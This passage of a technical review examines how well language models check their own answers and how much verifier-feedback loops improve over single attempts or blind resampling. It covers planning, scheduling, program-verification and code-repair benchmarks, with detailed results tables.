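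Self-checking failed most clearly on graph colouring. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, so its approval was, if anything, a slight sign that the answer was wrong. The difference between those rates could easily be chance, in which case its approval was uninformative. GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including its own correct colourings, so the loop ended on later, worse attempts and the score fell from 16% to 2%. Scores also fell in the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld, but only by two and four problems respectively, too few to support much.

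In Blocksworld the ratio was about 4.6, and self-checking helped, but it still did much worse than the same loop with VAL as the checker, which reached up to 87%.

GPT-4's critiques also contained errors. In graph colouring, they cited links that didn't exist and misstated the colours of points. In planning, they were often wrong about whether an action's preconditions held. One Game of 24 test used only expressions that equal 24. GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes calculated 24 and still rejected the expression.

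Kambhampati points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that a model's poor judgment is hardest to notice where it matters most, on tasks that rest on tacit knowledge. Nobody can write a sound verifier for these tasks to expose the model's bad judgments, so it is easy to mistake the model for as good a critic as any.

### What newer models can check

GPT-4's main fault in the two worst domains was rejecting correct answers. Newer models mostly make the opposite mistake. They recognise their correct answers but accept too many wrong ones, which breaks the checker's guarantee.

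The strongest evidence that self-checking can work comes from planning. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) check its own Blocksworld plans over up to ten rounds. Its score rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. When it judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, it reached 89.3%, compared with 91.5% for a loop that used VAL as the checker. In Mystery Blocksworld, its score rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the VAL loop's 37.3%. The model very rarely rejected a correct plan, and the most common error was accepting an incorrect one.

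Most of this gain came from the wording of the prompt. It gave the model the PDDL rules and told it to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them, and write out the resulting state, which is VAL's procedure carried out in text. In a test on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, this prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Final accuracy was 74.4% without the rules, and 64.0% without both the rules and the list of steps. A prompt that only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

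The claim that language models can't check their own plans is too strong, at least where the rules are explicit and the plans are short. But VAL clearly outperformed self-checking on larger Blocksworld problems (92.7% to 79.5%) and on a harder maze-like domain (52.3% to 43.5%). Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing from self-checking in Blocksworld.

Elsewhere self-checking has added much less. Lu and colleagues ran 37 open models on nine tasks, from Sudoku to factual questions, and found that a model gains least from checking its own answers and most from a checker from a different model family. Stronger solvers didn't gain more from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate check to find. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's,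 compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checkers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and least with factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of checker affects accuracy in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Three small open models each answered mathematics problems four times. When the four answers disagreed, a checker reviewed them and could overturn the majority vote. The researchers changed only the checker, keeping the candidate answers, prompt and decision rule the same. Accuracy on the three benchmarks fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points when the model that wrote the answers checked them, and rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points when gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, did.

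The likelihood ratio explains both results. On the researchers' development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. Choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer makes sense only if the checker's approval has a likelihood ratio above about 32. Approval from the small models had a ratio of 1.6 on one benchmark and 1.3 on another, which isn't enough to overturn any majority. For gpt-oss-120b the ratio was between 11.8 and 48.9, and most of the votes it overturned were closer than three to one, so they required a lower ratio. Because gpt-oss-120b differs from the small models in size, family and training, the experiment can't show which of these matters. The researchers also didn't test whether gpt-oss-120b would have done better by solving the problems itself.

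The small models often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The model quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

A model may also favour its own mistakes in particular. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. As checkers, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. Every model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem afresh didn't help much, since 79% of the time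 it made the same error or a compatible one. In a five-round loop on these questions, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and approved, while at most 6% ended up corrected.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that the skill transfers to judging other models' solutions.

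### Agents that run their own tests

Coding agents have an advantage over a model that only rereads its answer, because they can run the program and see the result. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten such agents on 89 command-line tasks. For each run, they found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. This let them compare the agent's own verdict with the test results.

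| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions it detects | Correct solutions it passes | Passed solutions that are correct | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 29.8% | 26.6% |

Putting the first three columns of figures into the formula gives 64%, 67% and 29%, almost exactly the measured shares in the fourth. The figures also show how much starting accuracy matters. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but the answers it passed were correct less than half as often because it made many more errors in the first place. A strong model's errors are probably also harder to spot, which would help explain GPT-5.5's lower detection rate.

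Self-checking helps these ten agents, whose accuracy rose from 31.9% for the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end. When an agent's tests found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but on average only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. Passing is weaker evidence because the agent chooses the tests, and they can't catch violations of requirements they don't cover.

### More judges

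A designer without a formal checker can have several models judge an answer, or one model judge it several times, and accept it only if every judgment is favorable. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this for proofs in ordinary language. Their system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, accepted a proof only if two specially trained versions of the model each gave it full marks eight times out of eight. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required.

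The team tested this rule on 300 proofs, treating the verdict of models from three other companies as the truth. The untrained model on its own, with eight unanimous votes, accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs and rejected 22.8% of the correct ones. The 16-vote rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When two dissenting votes were allowed, the rule accepted 17.0% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones.

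The strict rule suits a loop because a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool for later rounds, while a wrong proof that is accepted ends the search. But the panel was not sound, since it accepted two faulty proofs with full marks from every judge, and all eight votes from the untrained model agreed. One proof had a minor gap, and the other relied on a symmetry argument that a counterexample refutes.

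Extra votes help less than their number suggests because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges are worth about two independent votes. For example, the system's own verifier put its Olympiad total at about 32 points, as did the same three outside models when they graded the proofs afterwards. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the verifier and the outside models gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each.

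## How much do these loops improve on a single attempt?

Most studies compare a loop with one unaided answer from the same model, and the gains are often large. But the loop also rejects wrong answers, gives the model more attempts, and provides information about the previous attempt each time. Rejecting wrong answers doesn't raise the score by itself, because a system that stopped after rejecting a bad plan would leave the user with no plan. The verifier helps by letting the system recognise a correct answer when a later attempt produces one. A higher score therefore comes from the extra attempts, the feedback or both, and a single-attempt baseline can't separate their effects.

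### Early results with VAL

The first results came from GPT-4 with VAL as its critic. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of backprompts, and 70% of Logistics problems. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 had solved 35% of Blocksworld problems and 7.5% of Logistics problems in single attempts without a worked example.

The Logistics result is weaker evidence for VAL's feedback than it looks. By the pass@k formula, fifteen independent attempts with $p = 0.075$ would solve about 69% of the problems, almost exactly what the loop achieved. The close match is partly luck, because the formula overestimates when problems differ in difficulty. Repeated attempts without feedback would probably have scored below 69%, so VAL's messages may well have helped, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

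The loop solved only about 10% of Blocksworld problems when the researchers obscured the names. Kambhampati and colleagues expected this because GPT-4 rarely produces even a plausible plan for that version.

### Travel and scheduling

In the first travel study, by Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo went from 8 complete itineraries out of 180 (4.4%) to 37 (20.6%), and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from none to 9.

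TravelPlanner counts an itinerary as correct only if it satisfies every constraint, so small improvements on individual constraints can raise the score substantially. GPT-4 Turbo's single attempts met 84.9% of the individual commonsense constraints and 51.9% of the hard constraints. With the loop, it met 89.2% and 62.1%. These modest gains more than quadrupled the number of fully correct itineraries.

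*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* extended the test to three models and added three tasks from Natural Plan, a benchmark of everyday planning problems in plain English: calendar scheduling, trip planning and meeting planning. In trip planning, the model chooses the order in which to visit three to ten cities, using only direct flights and respecting fixed dates. One request covers ten European cities in 21 days and ends with a wedding in Oslo. In meeting planning, the model schedules meetings with as many friends as possible around a city, given travel times and each friend's availability.

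Each cell in the table gives the score for one attempt, then the score for up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Task (number of problems) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (180) | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
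| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every model improved on every task, but the comparison favours the loop. The researchers used the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics, so a model in the loop got up to ten attempts at the test, while the baseline got one. The comparison with prompting methods has the same problem. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o-mini scored 15% with the loop, 2.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and 0% with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions. Neither prompting method included a verifier to trigger another attempt.

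GPT-4o's trip planning score is the hardest to explain. On a single attempt it did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but after ten rounds it led GPT-4o-mini by 28 points. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o kept making a mistake that the critics' feedback could fix. The published scores don't include the error breakdown needed to test this.

For meeting planning, the researchers describe a critic that checks whether each meeting is possible, but the task also calls for meeting as many friends as possible. A feasible schedule that leaves out a friend could pass the critic and end the loop early.

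The study also reports how many of the hardest problems in each task were solved, again for one attempt and then for the loop.

| Hardest problems (number) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, three extra constraints (60) | 2 → 4 | 1 → 8 | 0 → 12 |
| Trips to ten cities (200) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 6 | 8 → 15 |
| Meetings with ten friends (100) | 0 → 5 | 8 → 19 | 11 → 32 |
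| Calendars for two people over five days (100) | 20 → 36 | 50 → 75 | 68 → 87 |

GPT-4o solved 640 trip-planning problems with the loop, but only 6 of the 200 that covered ten cities, so almost all of its 37-point gain came from trips with fewer cities. In calendar scheduling, the hardest problems were only slightly harder than average, and the loop helped about as much on them as on the rest.

### Changing the structure of the loop

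Two of the same study's changes to the loop, the room filter and the tree of attempts, made a large difference. The filter raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1%. This comparison is better controlled than those in the main table because both versions had a verifier and the same limit on rounds, and only the contents of the prompt differed. The unfiltered loop scored 23.9% in the main experiment, so two runs of the same system at temperature 0 differed by five trips. The filter's gain was 27 trips, which chance is unlikely to explain.

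The tree raised GPT-4o-mini's calendar score from 61.6% to 87.4%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored lower, reaching 83.3% with ten ordinary rounds.

Part of this gain came from generating several answers and letting the verifier pick one that worked, without any feedback. After the first prompt, before any critic had reported an error, the score was 45.2%, 8.3 points above the 36.9% for a single answer. The remaining 42 points combine the effects of feedback and the tree's extra guesses. Feedback with full reports did better than a bare rejection on this task.

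### The same benchmarks in 2026

Newer models solve many of these problems in one attempt. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, on samples of 50 problems per task, three times each. Without help, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0% on calendar scheduling, 84.4% on meetings and 98.4% on trips. It also scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on four planning tasks from PlanBench, the benchmark that grew out of the 2023 Blocksworld studies. One of these tasks was Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version on which GPT-4 had solved 1 problem in 600.

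OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82.9% on calendars and 85.3% on meetings, but only 5.3% on trips and an average of 28% on the PlanBench tasks. The two low scores probably reflect how the researchers ran the model more than its ability, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same PlanBench tasks. The grading is also uncertain. A language model judged whether each answer matched a single reference answer, but the Arizona State group had already found that some calendar problems have several valid answers. The group changed its scoring to accept them all, so the 2024 and 2026 calendar scores aren't strictly comparable.

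La Malfa and colleagues consider the Natural Plan benchmark already saturated. Their system, which translates the problem for a solver, did not clearly improve either of the two newer models' performance on it.

PlanBench's problems are also small by current standards. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Across their eight planning domains, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. They used VAL only to discard invalid plans and didn't send the errors back to the models. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks and 16 of 45 involving planetary rovers, so a feedback loop has plenty of room to improve the results.

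Travel planning has also stayed difficult. On the 533 solvable requests in *TREK* (2026), a newer benchmark, GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% and the median model for 6.6%. Of GPT-5.6's plans, 94.9% contained nothing invented and 86.3% were physically possible, but only 50.7% met all the traveller's stated and implied needs. A critic can easily detect a missing city but would have much more difficulty checking whether a trip suits the kind of person who asked for it, so a loop with hard critics would catch only some of these failures.

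A more recent loop shows that feedback can add little on the older problems when the generator is already strong. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined VAL with a syntax checker and a plan recogniser, a program that infers the goal of a sequence of actions. If the inferred goal differs from the real one, the model receives a warning. They tested older models on PlanBench's 1,200 tasks, with at most five rounds.

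| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% → 69.5% | 0% → 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% → 83.5% | 0% → 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% → 100% | 43.3% → 65.5% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved nearly all ordinary Blocksworld problems alone, so the loop had little room to improve its score. In the renamed version, it gained 22 points with the loop. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none of the renamed problems alone and gained about four points.

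Besides adding the loop, Zhang and colleagues translated the PDDL rules into plain English for the model. In their separate test of the components in Blocksworld, GPT-4o scored 53.3% with the PDDL files alone, 55.0% with the English prompt, and 69.5% with feedback as well. In this test, the feedback rounds added 14.5 points, less than half of the 34-point gain in the table. Both tests end at 69.5%, but their baselines are 35.5% and 53.3%, and the researchers don't explain the difference. For Claude 3.5, the English prompt alone added 15.2 points, slightly more than the feedback did.

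They also compared two rules for ending the loop. Stopping at the first valid plan solved 71.3% of problems, and 50.7% of all problems ended with the shortest possible plan. Continuing until the plan was as short as possible raised the share with the shortest plan to 54.7% but lowered the share solved to 63.2%. Some revisions turned a valid plan into an invalid one. A controller that saved the best valid plan so far would avoid this loss with almost no extra computation.

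### Programs and proofs

Program verification suits these feedback loops because the verifiers already exist. A common bottleneck is the loop invariant, a condition that holds before a program loop starts and after each repetition.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets $a$ to 0 and then adds or subtracts 1 in each of $m$ repetitions. A verifier has to prove that $a$ ends up between $-m$ and $m$. With a counter $j$ that starts at 1, GPT-4o correctly proposed that $a$ always lies between $-(j-1)$ and $j-1$. But it omitted the condition that $j$ never exceeds $m+1$, so the verifier couldn't determine $j$'s final value and the proof failed.

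Their system, LORIS, then asks the model to write out why its invariant should be enough. A second call to the model translates the steps of that argument into logical formulas, and the solver Z3 looks for a step that doesn't follow. In this case the model had reasoned that $j > m$ means $j = m+1$. LORIS reported that step as the mistake, and GPT-4o added the missing limit.

The main test used 460 C programs, with five runs on each and limits of ten minutes and 150,000 tokens per run. The middle column below shows how many programs the model solved on the first attempt in at least one of its five runs.

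| Model | Runs solved at first attempt | Programs solved by any of five first attempts | Runs solved with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 66.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.7% | 56.1% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.3% | 70.0% | 89.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.4% | 70.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4% | 52.6% | 81.9% |

The middle column shows the score when the model makes five separate attempts and the verifier chooses among them. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, this alone raises the score from 30% to 70%, so well over half of the loop's apparent gain could come from extra attempts. The loop still does better than this with fewer attempts. When o4-mini needed feedback to succeed, it took 1.19 rounds on average, or about two attempts in total. This is better evidence for the value of feedback than a comparison with a single attempt, although each round also includes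 extra calls to write and translate the proof.

Li and colleagues describe 140 of GPT-4.1's solved programs as solvable only through feedback, because all five of its first attempts failed. This is slightly too strong, since a sixth or tenth attempt without feedback might have solved some of them.

LORIS has a smaller advantage over other loops. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, two earlier systems that also combine a model with symbolic tools, solved 84.6% and 84.9% of runs with GPT-4.1. On 50 harder programs with non-linear arithmetic, LORIS solved 83.2% of runs, Clause2Inv 76.0% and LaM4Inv 38.8%. A successful LORIS run on the main set cost about $0.038 with GPT-4.1 and took 56 seconds. Clause2Inv took 12 seconds and used about a quarter as many tokens.

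*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise failed proofs in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. When a proof fails, the model writes a small query for the solver Z3 to find a concrete case that breaks it, then revises the proof, for up to ten rounds. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the case was a list containing −1 twice while the program's recorded maximum was 0.

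Both of the study's baselines are also loops. One returns Verus's error messages to the model, and the other, AutoVerus, uses a hand-written repair strategy for each type of error. Across the four benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 229 of 309 tasks with ExVerus, 213 with the plain error messages and 197 with AutoVerus. AutoVerus was at a disadvantage because it was built for an older version of Verus. On the easiest benchmark, all three systems solved 64 of 67 tasks. The largest difference was on 68 problems adapted from a well-known programming test, where ExVerus solved 28 and the plain loop 20.

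With DeepSeek-V3.1, ExVerus also cost less than AutoVerus ($0.04 per task versus $0.17) and took less time (12 minutes versus 50). With GPT-4o, it cost $0.42 versus $0.69 and took about as long. The study has no single-attempt score, so its results compare one loop with another but don't show how much of the total a model could have proved in one attempt.

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert et al., 2026) tested five models that run on an organisation's own machines, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Its system, VerIbmc, looks for invariants in 499 C programs. It first runs a program verifier called ESBMC alone, then tries simple conditions that need no model, such as "x is at least 1", and then starts a loop with a language model. The first two steps solved 189 programs. Some combination of model and method solved another 248, and none solved the remaining 62.

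The best configuration, which used the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, solved 431 programs (86.4%). It ran the whole set in 5.2 hours on a server with four graphics processors, without paying an outside provider. Across all models and methods, the loop found 65.1% of its model-assisted solutions in the first round, so most needed only one or two calls to the model. It found 85.1% within five rounds, though one solution took 171.

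Choosing a better model mattered much more than choosing a better method. With the same method, the strongest model solved 89 more programs than the weakest, while adding the symbolic steps to the loop gained at most 35 programs for any one model. GPT-OSS-120B gained only three, which is within the variation between its repeated runs (428, 431 and 428). Pirzada and colleagues also examined problems that only some combinations of model and method solved. On the three benchmark suites for which they give counts, the model was the main factor in 90 problems, the method in 18, and neither clearly dominated in 77. All of these methods are loops around the same verifier, so the results don't show that the loop itself matters less than the model.

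One of their methods tried four styles of prompt and then continued with the two most promising, under the same ten-minute limit as the ordinary loop. It solved fewer programs than the ordinary loop in nine of ten comparisons, and 57 fewer with the weakest model. The tree design used for calendar scheduling was different, but the contrast suggests that branching produced its large gain there mostly by allowing more guesses.

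### Where the gains are large

The scheduling and LORIS studies both used GPT-4o-mini, so its scores allow a rough comparison between the two domains. The share of initial failures that the loop repaired is $(L-S)/(1-S)$, where $S$ is the score for one attempt and $L$ the score with the loop. This measure accounts for how much room there was to improve.

| Task | One attempt | With the loop | Failures repaired |
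|---|---|---|---|
| Loop invariants | 31.4% | 81.9% | 74% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% | 61.6% | 39% |
| Meeting planning | 32.8% | 51.9% | 28% |
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% | 15.0% | 13% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% | 12.1% | 6% |

The first three tasks start from nearly the same score, yet the loop repaired almost three times as many failures in program verification as in meeting planning. One reason may be the form of the answer. An invariant is usually a few short conditions, and adding a missing one can leave the others unchanged, as in the example with $j$. Changing one meeting can make the traveller late for all the later ones. The loops also differ. LORIS gives more detailed feedback and allows as many rounds as fit within its limits, whereas the scheduling loop stops after ten rounds and runs at temperature 0, which makes its answers less varied.

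The loop has limited room to help when the generator alone solves nearly every problem, and it helped little when the generator alone solved none. DeepSeek-R1 solved 99.1% of ordinary Blocksworld problems alone, so the loop could add less than one percentage point. GPT-4o alone solved no ten-city trips and no renamed Blocksworld problems, and the loop raised those scores to only 3% and 3.8%, respectively.

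A low starting score can still improve a lot, though. GPT-4 went from 7.5% to 70% in Logistics, and GPT-4o from 3.4% to 40% in trip planning. The gain probably depends on how wrong the failed answers are, which the single-attempt score doesn't measure. A trip with one impossible flight may need only two cities swapped, while a plan for renamed Blocksworld may break the rules in most of its steps.

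## Do the loops beat simply asking the model again?

*Blind resampling* is a control that tests what feedback adds to the loop. After each failure, the model gets the original prompt again, with no mention of the failure, until the verifier accepts an answer or the attempts run out. In most studies that include this control, feedback does no better than resampling, and sometimes worse. The clearest exception is GPT-4 on Blocksworld, and feedback also did better in one recent study of newer models.

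### What a fair comparison needs

The feedback loop and repeated asking need the same verifier for a fair comparison, because extra attempts help little when nothing picks out the correct one. Stechly and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 each question 15 times and taking the most common answer. This scored 42% on Blocksworld, compared with 40% for a single answer and 68% when they used the verifier VAL to choose the answer.

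The feedback loop and resampling should also get the same compute budget. Most researchers instead match the number of attempts, which favours the loop, because a prompt that contains a failed answer and a criticism is longer and takes more compute to process. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2024) studied this extra compute for programming. According to *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), it found that the gains from letting a model repair its own programs were modest once the compute used for repair was counted, and that independent resampling could match them.

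Comparing a feedback loop with resampling alone can't show whether the content of the feedback matters. A backprompt usually contains the failed answer, a notice that it failed, an instruction to try again and a description of the error, and any of these can change the result. *Placebo feedback* keeps the form of the message but removes the information, for instance by replacing a compiler's error message with one from a different problem. If real feedback beats the placebo but only ties with resampling, the information helps, but something else in the prompt hurts the results by about as much.

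### GPT-4 with a sound verifier

Stechly and colleagues compared three levels of feedback with resampling on the problems from their self-checking test. The feedback loops again ran for up to 15 rounds and kept the full history. Binary feedback tells the model only whether its answer is correct, which gives it little more information than being asked again.

| Task | One attempt | Binary feedback | First error | All errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
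|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | n/a | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In graph colouring, resampling did as well as any kind of feedback, and more detailed feedback gave slightly lower scores. With 100 problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so those differences could be due to chance. So could the 10-point lead of first-error feedback in the Game of 24, which is only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference.

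In Blocksworld, by contrast, first-error feedback beat resampling by 19 points and binary feedback by 27. Those gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Binary feedback did somewhat worse than resampling, so the history of failed plans was no help without VAL's messages. A likely reason for the difference between domains is that a Blocksworld error can often be fixed locally. If VAL reports that the yellow block wasn't clear, GPT-4 can add a move that clears it. In graph colouring, changing one point's colour to fix a clash can create a clash with another neighbour.

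VAL gave equivalent messages in Mystery Blocksworld, but they had no measurable effect. So a message's value also depends on whether the model can use it.

Comparing the two methods at an equal number of attempts understates the case for resampling. By the formula given earlier, fifteen rounds with the full history use $15p + 105a$ prompt tokens, where $p$ is the length of the original prompt and $a$ is the length of a failed attempt with its feedback. Twenty-five fresh prompts use $25p$, which is fewer whenever $a$ is more than about a tenth of $p$. With 25 samples, resampling had the highest score in every domain except Blocksworld.

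Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That fits three of their four domains. In the fourth, Blocksworld, 15 fresh samples account for 28 points of the 47-point gain over a single attempt, and VAL's messages are the best explanation for the rest.

### Code models that see their own failures

Most of the later controlled experiments use programming tasks, where tests serve as the verifier. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, on 378 short Python tasks. The model first gave one answer at temperature 0. If that answer failed, the model got up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, because at 0 it returned the same program each time.

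Verma compared four kinds of retry. Resampling repeated the original prompt. The placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. The feedback version also gave the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The last version asked the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

| Model size (parameters) | One attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Test feedback | Feedback and diagnosis |
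|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

With test feedback, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt, the comparison that studies of feedback loops usually report, but 6.1 points lower than with resampling. Test feedback also used about twice as many output tokens as resampling (129,000 against 63,000), and the version with a diagnosis used more than five times as many. At 7 billion parameters, all four methods scored within three points of each other. Feedback never beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin.

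Verma's explanation is *anchoring*, a model's tendency to repeat its own failed attempt, or edit it only lightly, when the prompt contains it. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since scores hardly changed in a separate experiment when Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt.

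The penalty also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, another company's model family, and it was smaller for models with better first answers. Across six configurations, the loss from the placebo and the score on the first attempt had a correlation of 0.96. This is partly because a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer retries that the placebo can harm. Dividing the loss by the share of tasks that failed at first gives 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder at 6.7 billion parameters and 7% for Qwen at 7 billion. The harm from anchoring still seems to shrink as models improve, but less smoothly than the correlation suggests.

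In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated the parts of the feedback more finely and used harder cases. The experiment covered three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-problem pairs in which the model had failed all eight earlier attempts. Each method got four new attempts. A solution counted only if it passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones.

| Added to the original prompt | Solved, of 290 |
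|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The placebo replaced each failed test with a bullet point about requirements in general, and kept the program, the layout and the number of bullets the same. Real test results did better than the placebo on 22 problems and worse on 7, so the content of the feedback helped here, unlike in Verma's experiment. But showing the failed program had lowered the score by 18 problems, and adding the test results raised it by 18, which only brought it back to the level of resampling.

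The numbers are small and don't establish that feedback and resampling are equally good. The two methods tied in total, but they may have solved different problems. In a separate sample of 60 pairings, the advantage of real results over the placebo reversed. İşcan also tested whether the instruction to write a corrected solution caused the harm, and found no clear effect.

### Rewriting only the suspicious lines

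If a model tends to copy its failed program, it might do better with a smaller job, such as rewriting only the part that contains the fault. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this with larger models, of 26 to 32 billion parameters. The study collected 488 programs that had failed and scored each line by how closely it was associated with failing tests:

$$s(\ell) = \frac{n_f(\ell)}{\sqrt{N_f\,\bigl(n_f(\ell)+n_p(\ell)\bigr)}}$$

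Here $N_f$ is the number of failing tests, and $n_f(\ell)$ and $n_p(\ell)$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run line $\ell$. Suppose two tests fail. A line that both run, and no passing test runs, scores 1. If two passing tests also run that line, it scores about 0.71.

The model then replaced the highest-scoring lines and left the rest of the program fixed. The placebo rewrote the same number of lines elsewhere in the program. Each method, including resampling, had 16 attempts.

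The tests a user would normally have could locate a fault in only 44 of the 488 programs. Jha therefore added stronger tests, which raised the number to 177 but gave the method an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Fresh attempts still solved 49 of these problems, compared with 12 for rewriting the suspicious lines and 2 for rewriting random lines. The difference between 12 and 2 suggests that knowing the location was somewhat useful, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable for any single model.

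In 49% of the targeted rewrites, the models reproduced exactly the lines they had been asked to replace. Among attempts that did change the program, targeted rewrites still succeeded less often than fresh attempts (8.5% versus 11.3%). Widening the edit from one line to five didn't close the gap.

A targeted rewrite takes about 22 generated tokens, compared with 371 for a new program. But one fresh attempt succeeded 10.1% of the time, while all 16 targeted rewrites together solved only 6.8% of the problems, so rewriting is worthwhile only when the token budget is too small for a fresh attempt. Fresh attempts clearly did better for both Qwen models and for Mistral Small, which Jha added as a replication. For Gemma 4, Google's open model, the two methods didn't differ reliably on 34 problems.

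### How far results from code tests carry over

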